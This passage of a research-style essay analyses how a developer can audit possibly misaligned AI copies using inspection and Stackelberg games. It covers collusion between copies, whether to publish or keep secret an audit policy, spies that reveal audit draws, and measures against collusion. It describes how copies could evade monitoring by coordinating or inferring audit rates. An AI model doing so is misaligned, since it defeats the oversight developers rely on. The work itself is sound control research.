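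Three assumptions give very different results in the two-agent inspection game.

| What she assumes | Inspection rate per agent | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The agents have the game's payoffs and settle on honesty when it is an equilibrium | 10% | −0.20 |
| The agents have the game's payoffs and may collude | 27.8%, never both at once | −0.56 |
| Nothing about the agents' payoffs | 100% | −12 |

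In the first two rows, the leader has to go slightly above the stated rate to break ties, and neither agent may learn before acting whom she will inspect.

The guarantee of −0.56 holds however the agents coordinate, because just above 27.8%, each agent does best to comply whatever its partner does.

### Assuming nothing about payoffs

If the leader doesn't know what the followers want, she has to allow for every joint action. Write a for a joint action of the followers, and v for the payoff she can be sure of. She then solves:

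- maximise v,
- subject to Σ p(s₁) u₁(s₁, a) ≥ v for every joint action a, summing over her actions s₁,
- with all p(s₁) non-negative and summing to 1.

With n followers and m actions each, the program has m^n of these payoff constraints. The followers' payoffs don't appear in it.

In the two-agent game, the leader gains nothing by treating the agents differently, so let x be the inspection rate for each. Her expected payoff is −2x if both comply, −10 + 3x if one cheats and −20 + 8x if both cheat. Her payoff is lowest when both cheat, whatever the rate, and that payoff rises with x. She therefore inspects both agents every time, which guarantees her an expected payoff of at least −12.

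*Team–maxmin equilibrium* gives a linear program for the same problem from the team's side, assuming the team shares a random plan. The program treats the team as one player who chooses joint actions, and finds the plan with the highest worst-case payoff for the team. If the team wants only to hurt the leader, the two programs have the same value, so publishing her policy doesn't change this guarantee.

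Penalties don't change her guarantee either, because she can't assume that they will deter the followers. Her guarantee depends on how much damage an inspection prevents. If she lost 2 instead of 6 from an inspected cheat, it would rise from −12 to −4.

A leader who inspects everything won't necessarily lose 12. The next table shows her payoff from each policy under three kinds of behaviour.

| Policy | Agents settle on honesty | Agents collude when it pays | Agents cheat regardless |
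|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect each at 10% | −0.20 | −19.2 | −19.2 |
| Inspect each at 27.8%, never both | −0.56 | −0.56 | −17.8 |
| Inspect both every time | −2 | −2 | −12 |

If the agents do have the game's payoffs, full inspection leaves her 1.44 worse off than the policy against collusion. Full inspection is worthwhile only if she thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the agents will cheat regardless.

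Ignoring the followers' payoffs can also change where a leader inspects. In one example from Korzhyk and colleagues, a defender has one guard for three targets. The attacker finds them equally attractive, but the defender gains a different amount from catching it at each one. She guards each target with probability 1/3 to minimise the attacker's best payoff, but with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 to maximise her own worst-case payoff.

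### Auditing agents that settle on the worst equilibrium

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies a principal who knows the agents' payoffs but assumes they will settle on the equilibrium that is worst for her. One of its examples is the US Supplemental Security Income program. The program pays only applicants who claim less than $2,000 in countable assets, and it can't afford to verify every claim.

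The model has m types in a fixed order. Each agent knows its own type i, reports some type k and receives a payment pay(k), which rises with k. The principal audits a report of k with probability p_k, and each audit costs her λ. An audited liar pays a penalty pen(k) at least as large as the payment. An honest agent gets pay(i), and a liar who reports k gets pay(k) − p_k pen(k) on average.

A lie is worth the same to every agent who tells it, whatever the agent's true type. An agent therefore reports honestly if its honest payment exceeds the value of the best available lie, and tells one of the best lies if its honest payment is lower. If the two are equal, it might do either.

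Suppose the payments are 1, 2 and 3, and the penalty is the payment plus 1.5. If the principal audits a third of the highest reports and a fifth of the middle ones, falsely claiming to be the highest type is worth 1.5 on average, and falsely claiming to be the middle type is worth 1.3. The lowest type then claims to be the highest, and the other two report honestly. To make everyone honest, she has to audit slightly more than 44% of the highest reports and 29% of the middle ones.

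The threshold makes a good policy easy to compute. The principal considers every combination of a lowest honest type and a report for the liars to use. For each, she sets the audit rates so that this report is the best lie and every other lie is worth slightly less. She doesn't audit reports below the threshold. Her payoff is then linear in the value of the best lie, so she only has to check values close to the two ends of the range that produces this behaviour. With m types, that leaves on the order of m² candidates. Running totals let her evaluate each in constant time, so the whole search takes O(m²) time.

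The leader can guarantee a value as close as she likes to the best one, but an exact optimum may not exist. In an example from Das and colleagues, low and high types are equally common and receive payments of 1 and 2 respectively. A low type that claims to be high is penalised 4 if audited, so it expects 2 − 4p from lying and 1 from honesty, where p is the audit rate. If p is above 1/4, everyone is honest and the leader gets (4 − p)/2, which approaches but never reaches 15/8 as p falls towards 1/4. At p = 1/4, the low type is indifferent, and in the worst equilibrium it lies and the leader gets only 1/4.

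Pessimistic commitments against several followers are usually much harder to compute. The problem is easy here because, once the audit rates are fixed, no agent's payoff depends on what the others do. The agents therefore never gain by lying together, and in the worst equilibrium for the principal they simply break ties against her. The two-agent inspection game would work the same way without the bonus for joint cheating, and her guarantee would rise from −0.56 to −0.20.

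The model also assumes that agents draw their types independently and that each is too small to affect the overall pattern of reports. Independence matters little for fixed audit rates, because the principal's expected payoff is a sum over agents. Independence matters more if she adjusts her audits after comparing the reports with the pattern she expected. Fifty copies with the same type might all honestly report the same thing, so an unusual pattern would not be evidence of lying. Das and colleagues do not resolve the case of finitely many agents.

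A limited audit budget makes lies complementary even in this model. In the example with payments of 1, 2 and 3, suppose the principal can audit at most 22% of agents. If everyone claims to be the highest type, the chance of an audit is too low to make a false claim unprofitable. A developer who investigates only suspicious outputs faces the same problem. If she can investigate five outputs a day, she will certainly investigate a single suspicious one, but if fifty appear on the same day, each has only a 10% chance of being investigated.

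### Should she publish the policy?

Von Stengel and Zamir's theorem supports publishing the policy when there is one follower. With a team of followers, secrecy may help the leader, because the members can use a published policy to coordinate. In the game of the two sites, the leader loses 5/2 if a team sees her policy and coordinates on it, but at most 5/4 in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

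In the inspection game, a leader who keeps her policy secret cannot use it to deter cheating. The game is then simultaneous, and each agent cheats a fifth of the time in every Nash equilibrium, as in the game with one agent. This holds whether the two agents act separately or as a merged follower. The leader gets −4, compared with −0.56 if she publishes a policy that deters collusion.

The loss can be larger when some damage is hard to limit once it happens. Korzhyk and colleagues describe an attacker with two strikes and a defender with one guard for three targets. The defender loses 11 if the attacker strikes the sensitive target, or 10 if it is guarded. She loses 3 for a strike on either of the others if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. If the attacker can see her policy, she guards the sensitive target about two-thirds of the time, the attacker strikes the other two, and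 she loses about 5. If the attacker can't see it, she has no reason to guard the sensitive target, since a guard there reduces her loss by only 1. The attacker expects this and strikes the sensitive target and one of the others, and she loses 12.5 on average.

Secrecy works best when the two sides' interests are almost directly opposed. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, by Guo, An and colleagues, gives the example of a police station that is equally likely to have one patrol or two on a given day. If an unguarded district is attacked, the station loses 12 in district A or B and 2 in district C, and the attacker gains the same amount. On a day with two patrols, the station loses 1.5 on average if it commits publicly. If it disguises one patrol instead, the attacker can't tell how many there are and strikes A or B, both of which are guarded, so the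 station loses nothing.

But if the station also gains 8 by catching an attacker in C, publishing the policy becomes the better choice. The attacker then goes to C, where the station expects to gain 0.5. Audits resemble this second version, because both the developer and a misaligned copy do better if the copy complies than if it cheats and is caught.

Secrecy also fails if the copies can infer the policy, for instance from their training data. They may coordinate even if they infer it wrongly, because copies with the same weights and similar inputs may make the same mistake. Suppose the leader secretly guards site A 60% of the time, but both followers believe that she favours B. Both go to A and meet there, and she loses 2.2 on average, only 0.3 less than if she had published an even split.

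The leader can publish some features of her policy and hide others, a case that *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) analyses for security games. She should hide which outputs she has drawn for inspection. But in the two-agent game, she should publish that she never inspects both agents at once. If the agents know only the inspection rate, they may believe that she always inspects both at once. She then needs a rate of 35.7% to deter them from colluding, and her guarantee falls from −0.56 to −0.71.

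Followers who learn a rate by watching may misjudge it. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies followers with limited observations, in games where the leader's ideal commitment is mixed and her payoff drops sharply at that point. For any finite number of observations, she gets less from the ideal commitment than she would if the followers knew it exactly.

The shortfall can be large even in the one-agent inspection game. Suppose the leader inspects 11% of outputs, and the follower estimates her rate from 100 past outputs. About a third of the time, it sees fewer than ten inspections and cheats, which lowers her expected payoff from −0.11 to about −3.2. If she inspects 20%, the follower makes this mistake only about 0.2% of the time, and her expected payoff is about −0.22. Copies that read the same record would all make the same mistake, so a developer who relies on her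 track record should inspect well above the minimum rate that deters cheating.

### Making coordination harder

A developer can also try to make collusion less likely. Several measures in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* would restore assumptions that fail for copies of one model. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments of its own, so the evidence for each measure comes from human institutions or other researchers' work.

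| Measure | Assumption it would restore | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use different models | Types and errors are independent | Pricing experiments with language models |
| Restrict channels | Followers cannot share signals or what they learn | Auctions and cartel cases among firms |
| Assign partners at random | Followers have no lasting partnerships | Staff rotation at regulators |

According to the paper, Keppo and colleagues found in 2025 that language-model agents colluded less when there were more of them and their algorithms were more varied. This supports using different models to reduce collusion in pricing, but a developer can't infer from it how strongly the types of two different models are correlated.

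The benefit would be large if their types were independent. Suppose each model is misaligned with probability 10%, independently of the others, and all copies of a model share its type. The leader never inspects both agents at once, and sets her inspection rate just high enough to deter a misaligned agent that doesn't know its partner's type.

| How she pairs the agents | Rate | Her loss if agents can't recognise each other's types | Her loss if they can |
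|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 27.8% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| At random from a large pool, split equally among five models | 17.3% | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Always two different models | 13.0% | 0.26 | 0.45 |

Two different models are better than two copies even if misaligned agents can recognise each other, because the two different models are both misaligned only 1% of the time. Random pairing is worse than using copies in that case, since it sometimes puts two copies of the same misaligned model together while the leader inspects at a lower rate. These comparisons are based on expected losses. For a guarantee against a merged follower, which has to hold even when both models are misaligned and collude, the leader still needs to inspect at a rate of 27.8%.

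**Restricted channels.** Cutting communication can't help a team that faces a single adversary. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) shows this for games with several moves. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) points out that a team with enough communication does as well as a merged player. But restricting communication may not hurt the team. In the two-agent inspection game, the agents can collude without a channel because they only have to take the same action.

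A channel matters much more if it reveals the leader's draws. The 2017 paper includes a "spy", a team member who contributes only by observing the game and telling the others. Suppose a spy in the inspection game sees whom the leader will inspect and warns the agents. They then cheat whenever she won't inspect them, so her best policy is to inspect both every time, and her guarantee falls from −0.56 to −2. A developer should therefore prioritize hiding audit decisions from the copies, or make those decisions only after the copies have acted.

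Human regulators also restrict what potential colluders can learn from each other. For example, the European Commission had container shipping companies stop announcing non-binding plans for future prices, which might have served as signals. But restrictions can hinder legitimate teamwork and make it harder for an agent to report collusion. Copies may also find channels that nobody intended, as OpenAI's agents did.

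**Random assignment.** Regulators rotate staff so that no official grows too close to the firms they oversee. A developer can similarly change which copies work together and hide their identities from each other. In a pool of fifty copies paired at random, a copy meets the same partner once every 49 rounds on average, so it has little reason to rely on a promise to return a favour. For copies that pursue their own rewards, this restores the assumption that each game is separate and one-off. It does nothing to stop collusion among copies that share a goal, because any new partner has that goal too.

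The most direct evidence the paper describes comes from simulations by Chica and colleagues, in which pricing algorithms learned to collude, then largely stopped when the researchers added a large enough penalty for pricing above the market average. Because the algorithms learned from the penalty itself, the result supports using penalties during training more than it supports threatening a model whose weights are fixed.

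### Does worst-case planning cost too much?

Most of the gap between −0.20 and −12 arises because the worst-case plan assumes nothing about the agents' payoffs. A leader who knows those payoffs even roughly can do much better.

Suppose the leader knows only that an agent gains at most 2 by cheating uninspected, loses at least 6 if it cheats and is inspected, and gets a bonus of at most 6 if both agents cheat and neither is inspected. If she inspects each agent at rate x and never inspects both at once, each expects at most 8 − 20x from joint cheating. A rate just above 40% makes this negative and deters them, so her guaranteed payoff is −0.80.

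She can also allow for followers who don't always choose their best action. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) proposes planning for the response that is worst for the leader among those that give the follower a payoff within a small amount δ of its best. The paper considers a single follower, but the idea also applies to several followers merged into one. In the next table, the agents may choose any joint action whose total payoff is within δ of the highest total.

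| δ | Inspection rate per agent | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | −0.56 |
| 1 | 30.6% | −0.61 |
| 2 | 33.3% | −0.67 |
| 4 | 50% | −1.00 |
| 18 or more | 100% | −12 |

The leader loses little by adding a small margin, and leaving it out is risky. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) shows that in almost all games, an optimal randomised commitment is unstable. If the leader stays too close to it, a follower can cause her a large loss while giving up very little itself. At a rate of 28%, for example, the two agents would lose only 0.08 in total by cheating together, but the leader would lose 17.8.

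Das and colleagues prove that the principal in their model can get as close as she likes to her best-case payoff, even if the agents always settle on the worst equilibrium for her. This holds if, from one report to the next, payments rise by at least as large a proportion as penalties do. The result also requires that the agents don't affect each other, so a developer can rely on it only for tasks where cheating by one copy doesn't help another.

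The objection is stronger when many copies can help each other cheat. With ten agents and independent inspections, the leader must inspect at a rate of about 62% to deter collusion, which lowers her payoff by 6.2, compared with 1 at a rate of 10%. The higher rate is worthwhile only if she thinks the probability of collusion is above about 5.5%. If the copies share a goal, she may be able to deter them at a rate of about 15% by withdrawing every copy as soon as she catches one. This would lower her payoff by about 1.5.
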